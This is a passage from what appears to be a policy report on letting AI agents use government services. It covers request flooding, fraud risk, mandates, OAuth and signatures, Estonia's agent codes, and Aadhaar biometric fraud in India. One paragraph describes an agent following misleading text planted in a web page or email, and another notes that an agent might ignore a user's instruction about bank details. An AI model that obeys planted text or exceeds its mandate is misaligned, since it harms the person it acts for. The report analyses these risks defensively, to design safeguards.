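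The study also can't show how common flooding is. The model proposed services that might be affected, so 84 out of 2,288 is not a rate, and the third condition excludes every surge that nobody has publicly blamed on AI. Even the 87% may partly reflect what officials can notice. An official can often recognise a letter written by AI, but an online form with a name, a date and two ticked boxes looks the same whoever filled it in. A public body with short, structured forms therefore shouldn't assume that agents aren't filling them in.

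The damage so far has been moderate. Governments responded in just over half of the cases, mostly in small ways. They introduced AI tools of their own in 21 cases, added obstacles in 14 and made minor changes to the service in 13. Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to be able to stop most flooding. But the quickest responses, such as fees and caps, make services harder to use again, while a proper redesign can take years. A public body that waits for the surge may have time only for the quick responses, so it should work out beforehand which of its services are exposed.

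### Scoring a service for flooding and fraud

Schmitz and colleagues offer a risk matrix of 13 factors. Five affect how likely a surge in requests is: what agents can do, how many people have access to capable ones, how easily agents can use the service's interface, how much effort a request takes now, and how much the applicant stands to gain. Another four affect how well the service could handle the extra work. It helps, for instance, if requests arrive in a standard format that a computer can process, or if a digital identity system saves staff from checking who each applicant is.

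The remaining four factors determine how painful the government's response would be: whether the law fixes budgets and entitlements, whether staff must process every request, whether the budget assumes that many eligible people won't claim, and how much each successful request costs. The factors come mostly from theory and earlier surges in demand, and nobody has yet tested how well they predict flooding.

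The table applies the matrix to three services, with some factors combined and a last row for fraud. The scores are rough judgements about a typical version of each service, and an agency should replace them with its own.

| | Status query | Voluntary tax return | Objection to a property valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use for agents | High | Medium | High |
| Effort that now puts people off | Low | High | High |
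| Gain to the applicant | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Difficulty of absorbing extra work | Low | Medium | High |
| Legal duties and fixed entitlements | Low | High | High |
| Cost of requests that succeed | Low | High | Medium |
| Flooding risk overall | Low | Medium to high | High |
| Likely loss from fraud | Low, if access is secure | Medium to high | Low |

A status query already takes little effort, the answer is worth no money, and a computer can supply it. An agent might send a query every ten minutes, but the public body can limit the number of queries without harming anyone. The scores would be much higher in an office where an official has to look up each case and write a reply.

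Employees don't have to file a voluntary tax return, but filing one may bring a refund. Many people don't bother. Suppose 500,000 employees who never file are each due €300. If agents led half of them to file, the government would have to pay €75 million in lawful refunds that it had not expected to pay. Budgets often rely on people not claiming. The British Department for Work and Pensions, for example, bases its benefit budgets on past take-up. The score stays below the maximum because each person can file only one return a year and a computer can process many of the simple ones.

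A property owner can usually object to a valuation with a letter of any length, and an official may have to read it, look at comparable properties and give reasons for the decision. Loosemore's agent could have prepared such an objection for about 12p. Dutch valuation objections were among the more serious cases in the study, and the Dutch authorities responded by stopping intermediary firms from collecting fees on certain kinds of request.

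The matrix measures strain on the service, not theft, so a public body has to estimate the likely loss from fraud separately. A simple estimate of the loss per request is:

share of requests that are false × share of those that checks miss × average payment × share of the money never recovered

Suppose 2% of claims are false, checks miss a quarter of those, the average payment is $4,000, and the agency never recovers 90% of the money it pays on them. The agency then loses an average of $18 per claim filed. It can take some of these numbers from its own past cases, but it shouldn't assume they will stay the same once agents start using the service. If agents double the share of false claims and make them more convincing, so that checks miss half, the loss rises to $72 per claim.

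Services rank differently by fraud risk than by flooding risk. The valuation objection has the highest flooding risk in the table but little potential for fraud, because the property is in plain view and a successful objection usually just lowers the owner's tax bill somewhat. A tax return can send a refund to a thief's bank account, and the fake businesses in Australia showed how quickly that kind of fraud can spread. A change of bank details may be the most dangerous action a benefit office could let an agent take, even though it would rank near the bottom for flooding because people rarely need one and a computer can process it in a moment.

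### A ladder of actions

A single service can include both harmless and dangerous actions, so a public body should open it one action at a time. The ladder below ranks actions by how much harm a mistake or fraud could do.

| Action | Example | What could go wrong | Can the public body undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read public information | Look up who qualifies for housing benefit | Someone gets a wrong answer | Usually, if the person finds out in time |
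| Read personal data | Check how far a claim has got | A stranger sees private records | No |
| Prepare a draft | Fill in a claim for the person to check | The person overlooks an invented answer | Yes, until someone sends it |
| Submit | Send the claim | The office pays a false claim or refuses a valid one | Partly, and often slowly |
| Change payment details | Move benefit payments to a new bank account | A thief receives the money | Rarely |

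The order is not perfect. An agent that drafts a claim using only what the person has told it needs no official records, so an office might reasonably allow drafting before it lets agents read personal data. The order is also not based on technical difficulty. Changing an account number is one of the easiest tasks for an agent, and filling in an eight-page benefit form is one of the hardest.

An agent that uses a person's own login can already do everything the person can. If an office limits its new API to status queries but lets anyone with a password change bank details on the website, an agent will use the website instead. The limit therefore has to apply to the action itself, however the request arrives. For example, the office could require fresh confirmation from the claimant before it accepts a new account number. Estonia draws a related distinction between access, action and signature.

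Each further level of access requires different evidence. Before letting agents read personal data, the public body should know that they handle public information accurately. It can write a fixed set of questions with known answers, as Mendoza's team did, and repeat the test whenever the interface or a popular model changes. It also needs to show that an agent acting for one person can't open another person's file. Testers should try to open files using an expired permission, a withdrawn permission and someone else's permission, and every attempt should fail.

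To test drafting, the body should have agents fill in forms for fictional applicants whose correct answers it knows. It should count invented answers separately from blanks, because an applicant can easily see a blank. In Propel's trial, both agents made up an answer about a missing Social Security number. The test needs many drafts. If 300 drafts contain no invented answers, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, because the upper limit at 95% confidence is then roughly three divided by the number of drafts. At that rate, a million applications would include 10,000 with an invented answer. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below one in a thousand, the body would need about 3,000 drafts without an invented answer.

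Before it lets agents submit, the body needs to know whether people really check what the agent has written. It can find out by putting a wrong figure into some drafts in a trial and counting how many people correct it. If most people miss it, their approval is a weak safeguard. The body should also test, at several times the normal volume, whether its staff can clear flagged claims in time, which California's staff could not do in 2020.

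Letting agents change payment details requires the most evidence and offers the least benefit. Most people rarely change banks, so an agent would save them only a few minutes every few years. Before allowing it, an office should show that a tester with a stolen login and an agent can't redirect a payment. It should also show that the real claimant is warned in time to object, through a phone number or address that the agent can't alter. Many offices could reasonably decide never to allow it.

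Any trial should include everyone who will depend on the result. Before Boston replaced the search tool on its website with an AI version, it collected tens of thousands of ratings, according to Data-Smart City Solutions. These showed that 34% of users were satisfied with the new search, compared with 10% for the old one. The two cost about the same. The ratings were good evidence about the public but missed city employees, who complained after the switch that the search terms they had always used no longer worked.

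### What governments have opened so far

Most of the public openings to outside agents allow only the lowest level of access, reading public information. In the best-documented case, Boston launched an MCP server for its open data portal in October 2025, according to StateScoop's *Boston’s CIO wants the public — and other city governments — to use his*. The portal includes property records, building permits, rubbish collection schedules, snow emergency routes and requests to the city's 311 line, such as reports of potholes. MCP Market's *Boston Core* describes the access as read-only, so agents can't file a request or change a record.

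The server lets an agent search for a dataset, look up what its fields mean and then query it. The lookup helps because Boston often labels its data in its own terms. A resident who wants to know about potholes might not guess that "PWD" stands for the Public Works Department. Garces has also written sets of instructions that anyone can download. They guide Claude through the steps a policy analyst would take, such as framing the problem and comparing neighbourhoods.

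Boston began with city employees. When StateScoop interviewed Garces, he planned to let the public connect their own AI tools in the coming months. Starting with open data was sensible because the city had already decided that anyone may see it, so the worst likely result was a wrong answer. But because it uses open data, the pilot has not tested identity checks or fraud controls. Garces has mentioned that a server could also connect to the systems for permits and recreation facility bookings, but those would be considerably riskier.

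The federal servers that Mendoza's team built and published as demonstrations are also read-only. The team recommends that agencies run official servers and list them in a central register, so that people can tell them from the unofficial ones already in use. Official and unofficial work can be hard to separate. In Zurich, a city employee built a server for the city's more than 900 open datasets, spread over six APIs. Users had to install it on their own computers, so a private company put it online for everyone, as Liip's *City of Zurich's 900 open data sets now have an MCP server* explains. In New York, the civic group BetaNYC offers agents information on parking rules, school closings, city spending and pending legislation through its *AI Tools*. These projects are useful, but a resident who gets a wrong answer may not know whether to complain to the city, the group that built the server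 or the company that runs the agent.

Governments have gone further with agents they run themselves. Ukraine's Diia.AI issues certificates and accepts payment of fines, which would put it on the fourth rung. Germany has concentrated on agents used inside the administration. DigitalService's *Agentic AI Hub* describes twenty pilot projects in cities and rural districts, chosen from almost 600 applications. In both countries, the public body can choose the agent and set its limits, so neither example shows how to deal with an agent that a stranger has chosen and a private company runs.

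That keeps Boston from going further for now. In Civic Roundtable's *Spotlight on Service*, Garces gives the example of someone wanting ChatGPT to pay a parking ticket. The city would first need a secure way to verify that the person had authorised the payment. It has started building a reusable digital identity for this, which so far works only for companies and people who register as suppliers to the city.

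## Establishing whom an agent acts for and what it may do

If someone asks ChatGPT to pay a Boston parking ticket, the city needs to know whose agent it is dealing with, whether that person asked for the payment, and how much the agent may spend. Public offices already answer these questions about accountants, solicitors and the adult children of elderly claimants. But many people who want an agent's help will give it their password, and then the office can't check whom the agent acts for or what it may do.

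### Why sharing a password fails

Suppose Ruth Cole, a tenant on housing benefit, gives an agent her password and asks it to report that her rent has gone up. When the agent signs in, the housing office's records show that Ruth has signed in. *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026), written in a personal capacity by a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, compares this with hiring an accountant. When an Estonian accountant files a client's tax return under her own login, the tax office knows that she is not the client, what the client lets her do and when her authority ends. The office would know none of this if an agent filed the return with the client's login.

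The password also gives the agent more power than it needs. Ruth wanted to change one figure, but the agent can also read her medical evidence, withdraw her claim or send her benefit to another bank account. The office can't restrict the agent without restricting Ruth, because it can't tell them apart. Ruth can tell the agent to leave her bank details alone, but the agent may misunderstand or ignore her, and the office can't enforce her instruction.

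Ruth also can't easily take the power back. If she changes her password, she also locks out her daughter, who helps with the letters. If criminals steal thousands of saved passwords from the operator, the office can't block only the affected accounts, because it doesn't know which claimants use that operator.

Shared passwords also weaken the evidence in a dispute. If the form gives the wrong rent, Ruth may truthfully say that the agent made the mistake, but the log shows only her name. A dishonest claimant could enter a false figure himself and blame the agent.

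Sending a one-time code to Ruth's phone doesn't help much, because she wants the agent to get in and will give it the code. It may even do harm, because people who get used to handing over codes are easier targets for account thieves.

### What a mandate contains

The alternative is a mandate, which is a recorded, limited and revocable permission to act for a principal. Ilves describes Estonia's existing mandates as machine-readable links between two identifiers, which record who grants the power, who receives it, what it covers and when it ends. A mandate for an agent needs a few more fields, because the agent and its operator are separate. Ruth's might look like this:

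| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Mandate number | HB-20418 |
| Principal | Ruth Cole, housing benefit account 55-301 |
| Agent | Rent assistant, agent number A-7713 |
| Operator | Example Ltd, registered operator R-112 |
| Service | City housing benefit |
| Permitted actions | Read the status of her claim; prepare a change of rent; submit it once she has confirmed it |
| Excluded actions | Everything else, including changing bank details and passing the mandate to another agent |
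| Money limit | May report a rent of up to €900 a month; may not make payments |
| Valid | 1 to 31 March 2027 |
| Means of revocation | Ruth can withdraw it online, by phone or at the counter; the office can suspend it at any time |
| Approval | Ruth, with her own login, on 1 March 2027 at 10.42 |

The money limit needs careful wording. A limit of €200 per payment, with no limit on the total, would let an agent that pays once a minute spend €12,000 in an hour. In Ruth's mandate, the limit applies to the rent the agent may report, so if the agent misreads €860 as €8,600, the office's system will reject the form.

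Choosing which actions to permit is harder, because very specific permissions are safe but tedious to set. Ilves counts more than 191 separate permissions he can grant for Estonian tax and customs reporting alone. An accountancy firm may want that much control, but a tenant shown that many boxes will probably tick them all. A benefit office could instead offer a few ready-made mandates, such as "check my claim" or "report a change of rent", and keep the full list for professionals.

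The office also has to make sure that Ruth herself approves the mandate. An agent that controls her browser can click "approve" without her. The office should therefore ask for her approval on a device the agent doesn't control, usually her phone, and describe the powers she is granting in its own words instead of the agent's.

### Checking one request

On 9 March, Ruth's agent asks to submit a new rent of €860 a month. The office's system makes these checks:

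1. It checks the digital signature on the request against the key that Example Ltd supplied when it registered. This stops impostors who use the company's name. It also checks that the office has not suspended the company.
2. It looks up mandate HB-20418 in the official register. It does not rely on a copy sent by the agent, because someone could have altered it.
3. It checks that the agent and operator are the ones in the mandate. Another company's agent can't use Ruth's mandate, even if it has somehow learned the number.
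4. It checks that the mandate has not expired and that Ruth has not withdrawn it. It has to do this at the moment of the request. If the system updates its list of withdrawn mandates only at night, an agent that Ruth dismisses at breakfast keeps its powers all day.
5. It checks that Ruth could take this action herself. She can't authorise an agent to change a neighbour's claim, or to reopen one of her own that she has no right to reopen.
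6. It compares the action and the amount with the mandate. The agent may submit a change of rent, and €860 is below the limit.
7. It sends the new rent and the full declaration to Ruth's phone and waits for her to confirm them. Her confirmation covers only what she has seen, so if the agent changes the form afterwards, she has to confirm it again.
8. It records the request, the mandate number and the result of each check, and sends the form on to the office's usual checks on claims.

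If the agent only requested the claim's status, the system would skip the seventh check, and Ruth wouldn't have to do anything. If the agent tried to change her bank details, the request would fail at the sixth check.

A failed check is weak evidence of fraud. An expired mandate usually means that someone forgot to renew it, so the system should return an explanation that the agent can pass on to Ruth. It should disclose less when an agent requests a stranger's file, because even the reply "you have no permission to see this claim" would reveal that the stranger is claiming benefit.

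### Ways of proving authority

The oldest method is to register human representatives, such as accountants, lawyers and welfare advisers. The office knows who they are, can limit each one to certain clients and tasks, and often has a professional body to complain to. But representatives charge fees or have long waiting lists, which is partly why people turn to agents. Registration also doesn't show who did the work. An accountant can give her own login to an agent, which recreates the shared password problem and puts all her clients' files at risk. Representative status doesn't guarantee good work either, as Intuit's faxed SNAP applications showed.

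OAuth is an open standard that many websites use to let an outside program act on a user's account. The agent sends Ruth to the housing office's login page, where she signs in and sees what the agent is asking for. If she agrees, the office issues an access token, a piece of data that the agent attaches to each later request. The agent never learns her password. The token's "scope" limits what the agent can do, for example letting it read claims but not change them. The token can expire within minutes or hours, and the office can cancel it without affecting Ruth's own login. The Model Context Protocol, which Boston's data server uses, relies on OAuth when a server needs to control access.

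Ordinary OAuth tokens have two weaknesses here. First, a basic token works for whoever holds it, so a thief who copies it can use it until it expires. Newer extensions address this by tying the token to a secret key that stays with the agent's software. Second, scopes tend to be broad, for example "manage claims", with no room for details such as a €900 limit. Another extension adds such details, but the public body still has to define and check them. Broad scopes matter more for agents than for ordinary apps, because an agent decides what to do as it goes along and may use any power the token gives it, while a budgeting app uses its token in ways its developer has programmed.

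Web Bot Auth addresses a different problem, identifying the operator. The operator publishes a public key on its website and signs each request with the matching private key. Anyone who receives the request can use the public key to check that it came from that operator and that nobody changed the signed parts on the way. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, set up a working group on the method in 2025, and OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in a similar way that year.

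A valid signature from OpenAI shows that OpenAI's agent sent the request, but not which user asked for it or what that user allowed. That is enough to give the agent public information, where the office mainly wants someone to contact if an agent misbehaves, but not to open Ruth's file. Signatures also work poorly for people who run an open model on their own computer, because they are their own operators and few of them will register a key with every office they deal with.

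Norway combines several of these features in Altinn, the platform businesses use to send forms and reports to public bodies. A software supplier first registers its product. A business then approves a "system user", an account for that product, and gives it particular rights, such as filing one kind of report. The software identifies itself to Maskinporten, the state's login service for machines, and receives a token that names the system user. The public body can then see which business the software acts for and which supplier's product it is. The business can remove the system user without changing any employee's access.

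Altinn's system users are the closest of these methods to a full mandate, but Norway designed them for business software that does the same job every month. An agent with the same rights might do something the business didn't expect. The method also relies on a manager who understands the rights and remembers to remove them, and it's hard to expect the same of someone who claims a benefit once every five years.

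| Method | Shows whom the agent acts for | Shows the operator | Limits the agent's actions | Can be withdrawn separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared password | No, the agent looks like the principal | No | No | No |
| Registered human representative | Yes | Not if the representative uses an agent | Yes, but the limits apply to the representative | Yes |
| OAuth token | Yes | Yes, if the operator has registered | Yes, often broadly | Yes |
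| Web Bot Auth | No | Yes | No | No, though the office can block the operator |
| Altinn system user | Yes, for businesses | Yes, the software supplier | Yes | Yes |

A public body can combine these methods. Ruth's mandate would work well with a signature to identify Example Ltd, a short-lived OAuth token for each session, and a register that records the mandate's limits and whether she has withdrawn it. For public information, the signature alone would be enough. The register is probably the hardest part for a small office to build, so it makes sense for several offices to share one.

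### Standards work in the United States

The United States has begun work on standards for agent identity, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines tell federal agencies how to check people's identities and logins. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure AI agents, and in February the center announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Also in February, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how to identify agents, decide what they may do and keep a record of their actions. The paper proposed building on existing standards, including OAuth.

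That approach is sensible, but the paper concentrated on agents that organisations use in their own systems. A company that gives an agent access to its files already knows its employees and can choose the agent. A benefit office has to deal with a stranger's agent, run by a company it may never have heard of. None of these early documents gives the office a test that such an agent must pass. An agency that opens a service before such a test exists should keep its mandates separate from the technology that carries them, so that it can adopt a new standard without asking every claimant for permission again.

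### Estonia's plan for agent codes

Estonia wants to fit agents into the system of mandates it already has for people. On 17 June 2026 an advisory board set up by the prime minister, Kristen Michal, agreed that the country should create "AI ID codes", and Michal backed the proposal. According to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), people and companies should be able to give an agent limited powers, such as only viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up a payment or spending up to a certain amount. The decision was to develop a solution and did not give any agent access.

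Estonia's system for identifying people helps explain why agents would need a code. Every resident has an eleven-digit personal code, which government registers, banks and pharmacies all use to refer to the same person. The code is not secret and even appears on invoices. Ilves calls it an address, not a lock, because acting as someone also requires their ID card or phone-based login and the PINs.

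Mandates link these codes. If a bakery lets its accountant apply for permits, the mandate contains the bakery's registry code, the accountant's personal code and her powers. Pääsuke, a state system for managing rights of representation, lets the public services connected to it check such powers. An agent can't be given a mandate like the accountant's because it has no code of its own.

The agent code would fill that gap. In the design Ilves described in August, each person could request a second code in the same format as their personal code but visibly different, probably starting with 9. A separate register would link the code to its owner, who could use it with any agent software and attach mandates to it.

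This would save people from registering a new code each time they changed software. However, Ilves cites Taavi Kotka, another former government chief information officer, who points out that a person might run dozens of agents in a day. If they all use one code, the office can tell from it that one of Ruth's agents sent the wrong rent, but not which one. The office would still need the agent and operator fields in her mandate to find the company whose software made the mistake and check whether other claimants had the same problem.

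#### Aruait

A code is of little use until public services can check it. Aruait, also called Reason Reserve, is a project of Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) that covers how a public body verifies an agent's authority. The government's work on AI identity covers how a person gives the agent that authority. RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* lists a budget of €1 million for the project, which runs from May 2026 to April 2028.

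Aruait will work out how a service can establish whom an agent represents and what the agent may do, and what the service needs to know about the people or organisations responsible for the agent. It will also draw up common technical requirements and test one complete service process. RIA has not yet decided whether existing systems are sufficient or need additions, so it is too early to assume that Pääsuke will hold the agents' mandates. As of October 2026, RIA had not announced a date for consulting the companies that might build the technology.

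The project's most useful idea so far is to separate access, action and signature. Access means retrieving information, action means submitting or changing something, and signature means a person's formal approval. RIA says permission for one should not automatically include permission for the next. For example, the bakery's owner could let an agent look up the conditions of her permit and submit an application for a new one, but sign the application herself.

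Many online services blur these three steps, because one login lets a person read, submit and sign in a few minutes. That causes little trouble when the same person does all three, but with an agent, the office has to decide which steps need the person, and the answer will vary. Requiring a signature for every address lookup would make the agent useless, but letting the agent sign anything would make the signature a formality that software completes. RIA leaves open when a person must sign, which the trial is supposed to help answer.

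A million euros over two years should pay for analysis and one trial, but not for rebuilding every public service. Other governments can use Aruait's questions now but will have to wait for evidence that its answers work.

#### The bill

The legislation has moved faster than the trial. *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), from Деловые ведомости in Estonia's Russian-language business press, reports that the ministries had 12 days to comment on a draft law and that practitioners, state agencies and lawyers were already criticising it. By the deadline, only the State Chancellery and no ministry had approved the draft, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026).

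By then the government had narrowed its original plan, which would have let both people and companies register agents, with several per person. Under the revised plan, only individuals can register, with one agent each, and the government will see how that works before going further. This is a safer start, but it leaves out the bakery and its accountant, who have the most routine paperwork to hand over and the most practice in managing mandates.

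The most detailed criticism came from Cybernetica, a technology company that helped design Estonia's digital government. In 11 pages of comments, it called the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous, and advised ministries to reject it as written. Arne Ansper, a development manager at the company, argued that registering an agent does not make it secure, and that the agent would also need a strong way to prove its identity and to sign, comparable to the ID card or phone-based logins that people use. He warned that agents with broad powers but weaker security could make the whole system less secure.

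Ansper is right that an agent code needs a secret key to go with it. If the code is as public as a personal code, anyone can copy it into a request, and only the key can show that the request came from the right software. His point about signing is harder to settle. An agent needs to sign its requests so that the office knows where they came from. But if that signature has the same legal force as Ruth's own, the agent can commit her to things she has never read. The law would have to distinguish the agent's signature from hers.

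Estonia's cabinet approved a bill on 12 November 2026. According to Teige's *Estonia’s Code for AI* (2026), it would amend the Public Information Act to let people register an agent code. Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026) reports that the stated aim is to let services distinguish a person's own actions from an agent's, and to keep the agent's actions safe, controllable and linked to a particular person. The same report says supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a PR stunt. Parliament must still pass the bill before it becomes law. Cybernetica commented on the October draft, so some of its comments may no longer apply.

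If parliament passes the bill soon, Estonians may be able to register codes well before Aruait ends in April 2028. The register could then fill with codes that few services can check. That would do little direct harm, but people might think registered agents are safe, which is the mistake Ansper warned against.

A separate bill, which would also amend the Public Information Act, could help people notice misuse. Estonia's data tracker shows people which state bodies have looked at their data. It covers 22 databases, and agencies join voluntarily. According to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026), the government has approved the bill, which would extend the tracker to about 300. The minister responsible said the tracker had already helped uncover several cases of misuse and a cyberattack. To help someone catch a misbehaving agent, though, the tracker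 would have to list the agent's lookups separately from the owner's.

### Does an agent code give AI legal rights?

Estonia's agent code identifies software that acts for someone. Any power the software has comes from that person, who can take it back. The code does not give an agent legal rights in the usual sense, which would require it to be able to own property, make contracts for itself or go to court. Bloomberg's headline on the June decision, "Estonia to grant AI bots legal rights with personal ID numbers", was therefore wrong about the plan, as was a former Estonian minister who wrote of the world's "first official non-human member of society".

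The government is partly to blame for the confusion. It promised "digital identities for AI agents" in its announcement, and Michal called the code "an AI personal identification code" in a post quoted in ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026). By October the economy minister, Liina Vahtras, was explaining that the codes would not give agents identities of their own, but would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. Ilves says much the same, though he writes that Estonia is "not (now)" aiming to give agents rights or legal personhood, which leaves room for a later government to try through a different law. The code also doesn't settle who is liable when an agent makes a mistake.

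### What a valid mandate cannot prove

A mandate proves that an agent has authority to make a claim, but it doesn't prove that the claim is true. Suppose Ruth has a lodger whose rent she should declare, and she tells her agent to leave it out. The operator's signature is genuine, the mandate is in force, the amount is within the limit, and Ruth confirms the form on her phone. The claim passes all eight checks even though it is false. The mandate does make it harder for her to blame the agent, because the office can show that she approved the exact words.

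A mandate also doesn't prove that the agent is doing what its principal wants. An agent may read text in a web page or email that someone wrote to mislead it, and follow that text as if it came from Ruth. The request comes from the right agent under a valid mandate, so the office has no reason to refuse it. But the damage can't go beyond what the mandate allows. An agent that may only report a change of rent can't redirect her benefit.

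People can also grant a mandate under pressure. A violent partner might stand over Ruth while she approves one, then use the agent to track her claim and read her new address. A short expiry period limits how long he has access. It also helps if she can cancel the mandate by phone or at the counter, since he may be watching her screen.

Stolen identities are the most serious problem. If a thief enrols as Ruth, the office will treat him as the principal. He can then issue a technically valid mandate in her name and approve each form on a phone he controls. Mandates would have stopped few of the pandemic payments California made to claimants it could not identify, because any thieves among them could have signed their own mandates.

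Mandates might even make such fraud easier. A thief with 100 stolen identities could authorise an agent for each and have the agents file all the claims in a morning. Staff may also trust a claim more because it comes with a signed mandate from a registered operator, although neither the mandate nor the operator's registration shows that the person behind the claim is real.

Mandates leave evidence that shared passwords don't. An office can see that 100 new claimants authorised agents from the same small operator within an hour, and look more closely at their claims before paying. It has to be careful not to assume fraud, because a popular operator will have thousands of honest customers, and an advice charity may help 100 tenants on the day a new benefit opens.

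The office can also notify the real person whenever someone creates a mandate in her name. This works well if Ruth was already a claimant and the office writes to an address or phone number it had before the mandate. It fails if the thief enrolled first, because the only contact details on file are his. The office therefore has to establish who someone is before letting them authorise an agent.

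## Checking identity and consent: what India Stack shows

India Stack is a group of national digital systems that let people in India prove who they are, share documents and financial records, and make payments. Hundreds of millions of people use them, and fraudsters have had plenty of time to find the weak points.

India Stack is built on Aadhaar, a twelve-digit number that the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) gives a resident after recording their fingerprints, irises, photograph and basic details such as name and address. Electronic customer verification, or e-KYC ("know your customer"), lets a bank get those details from UIDAI instead of photocopying papers. DigiLocker gives people digital copies of documents such as driving licences, signed by the office that issued them. Account Aggregators are licensed companies that pass financial records from one institution to another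 when the customer consents. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI), run by the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), moves money between bank accounts in seconds.

Suppose Asha, a tailor, uses her phone to apply for a loan to buy a sewing machine. The bank gets her name and address through e-KYC and her business registration from DigiLocker. An Account Aggregator sends it six months of transactions from her savings account at another bank. She repays the loan through UPI, and the bank never meets her or handles any paper.

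### How an Aadhaar check works

1. The bank registers with UIDAI before it sends any requests. The law limits who may do this, mainly to public bodies that pay benefits, banks, phone companies and other organisations that the government has approved. UIDAI issues a licence key, and the bank's requests have to go through an approved intermediary with a secure line to the central database.
2. The bank tells Asha what it wants to check and asks for her consent. She enters her Aadhaar number or a temporary substitute for it.
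3. She supplies a one-time code, a fingerprint, an iris scan or an image of her face. The device encrypts this so that only UIDAI can read it. A fingerprint has to come from a type of scanner that UIDAI has approved.
4. The bank adds its own identifier, its licence key and a transaction number, then signs the request and sends it.
5. UIDAI compares the evidence with the one record it holds under that number. It does not search the whole database for the owner of an unknown fingerprint.
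6. UIDAI returns a signed yes or no, with the time and a reference code. For e-KYC it also returns her name, address, date of birth, gender and photograph.

A "yes" from UIDAI does not show what Asha agreed to. The request has a field for her consent, but the bank's software fills it in. UIDAI never sees the loan form, and the law forbids it to collect the purpose of a check. That protects Asha's privacy, but it means the bank has to link the check to the exact terms she approved. A benefit office that relied on Aadhaar would have to do the same.

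The kinds of evidence also prove different things. The phone, not UIDAI, runs the check in the last row by recognising its user.

| Evidence | What a match shows | How it can mislead | Can an AI agent supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time code | Someone can read messages sent to the registered phone number | A thief talks the owner into revealing it | Yes, if it can read the messages |
| Fingerprint on a scanner | The print matches the record | A copy passes as a real finger | Not from an ordinary phone or browser |
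| Face on a camera | The face matches the record | A photograph or video passes as a live face | Not if the check for a live face works |
| Fingerprint or face that unlocks a phone | Someone enrolled on that phone approved the request | A relative has also enrolled, or the owner approves out of habit | Not normally |

### What an Account Aggregator consent record limits

The Account Aggregator system deals with consent much more precisely. Before any data moves, the customer approves a consent record that both institutions' software can read. Asha's might look like this:

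| Field | Asha's entry | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and accounts | Asha, savings account ending 4411 | Her other accounts stay out |
| Data provider | Her savings bank | Which institution releases data |
| Recipient | The lender | Who may receive it |
| Purpose | Assessing one loan application | What the lender may use the data for |
| Type of information | Transactions | The provider sends no other type, such as her profile |
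| Period of the data | 1 January to 30 June 2026 | How far back the lender can look |
| Start and expiry | 6 to 13 July 2026 | When the lender may ask |
| Frequency | Once | How often it may ask |
| Mode | Store | Whether it may keep the data or only view it |
| Data life | 30 days | How long it may keep the data |
| Filter | Transactions over Rs 500 | Which entries the provider sends |
| Status | Active | Whether Asha has paused or withdrawn consent |
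| Digital signature | The aggregator's | Changes that anyone makes after approval |

The savings bank can enforce many of these limits itself. If the lender asks twice, or asks on 14 July, the savings bank can refuse. But once the lender has a copy of the data, technical controls can't stop it from using the data for marketing or keeping it for a year. Those limits depend on audits and penalties. Withdrawing consent stops further requests but does not retrieve what the lender already has.

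The aggregator passes on encrypted data that it can't read, so the company that manages Asha's consent can't profit from her bank statements. Public bodies could copy that separation, as well as the fields for purpose, period and data life. The mandate for Ruth, the housing benefit claimant, had none of those fields, and it would need them before her agent could read her medical evidence.

The record does not ensure that the person chose freely. The lender decides what to ask for, and someone who needs a loan will probably approve sharing five years of transactions if the lender insists.

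### Fraud with copied fingerprints

The best evidence of how biometric checks fail comes from the Aadhaar-enabled Payment System (AePS), which lets people use their bank accounts where there is no branch. A shopkeeper acts for a bank as a "banking correspondent". The customer gives her Aadhaar number and puts a finger on the shop's scanner, and the shopkeeper hands her cash from her account. She needs no card, phone or PIN. People make 550 to 630 million such withdrawals every six months, according to Prokerala's *Aadhaar-based cash deposits jump 42-fold in four years, RBI report shows* (2026).

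MicroSave's *Frauds—the Achilles' heel of AePS transactions?* (2025) describes a customer it calls Radha, who went to a correspondent called Kiran near Varanasi to check her balance of Rs 6,300, about $75. A month later the money was gone, and Radha accused Kiran of taking it. Police opened a case against Kiran, then found that someone about 400 km away had made the withdrawal, which the bank's system had recorded as an ordinary successful transaction. A few days before Radha's visit to Kiran, a stranger had asked her to "reverify" her fingerprints for a subsidy and may have copied them then.

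Fraudsters also took fingerprints from land records on a government website, a police officer in Haryana told the news site Scroll (*11% of cyber financial frauds done through Aadhaar-enabled payment in 2023*). Radha could change a stolen password, but not a fingerprint. A public body that publishes scanned documents may therefore be giving away evidence that another body uses to check identity.

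#### The official figures

The official figures on losses are inconsistent. NPCI counted Rs 58.6 million in customer losses on about Rs 10.7 trillion of transactions between January 2019 and May 2023, or about five rupees per million, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Transactions and financial fraud through Aadhar Enabled Payment System* (2023). But citizens had reported around 29,000 incidents to the national cybercrime portal by July 2024, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Biometric Cloning for Financial Fraud* (2024). MicroSave puts the usual loss at Rs 5,000 to Rs 6,000, so 29,000 incidents would come to at least Rs 145 million, more than twice NPCI's total. The complaints cover another year and some are probably mistaken, but NPCI's figure still looks too low.

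The home ministry's cybercrime centre also attributed 11% of online financial fraud in 2023 to AePS. MicroSave applies this share to 1.13 million cases, which would give about 124,000 AePS cases in one year, over four times the number the ministry gave parliament for all years. These figures can't all measure the same thing.

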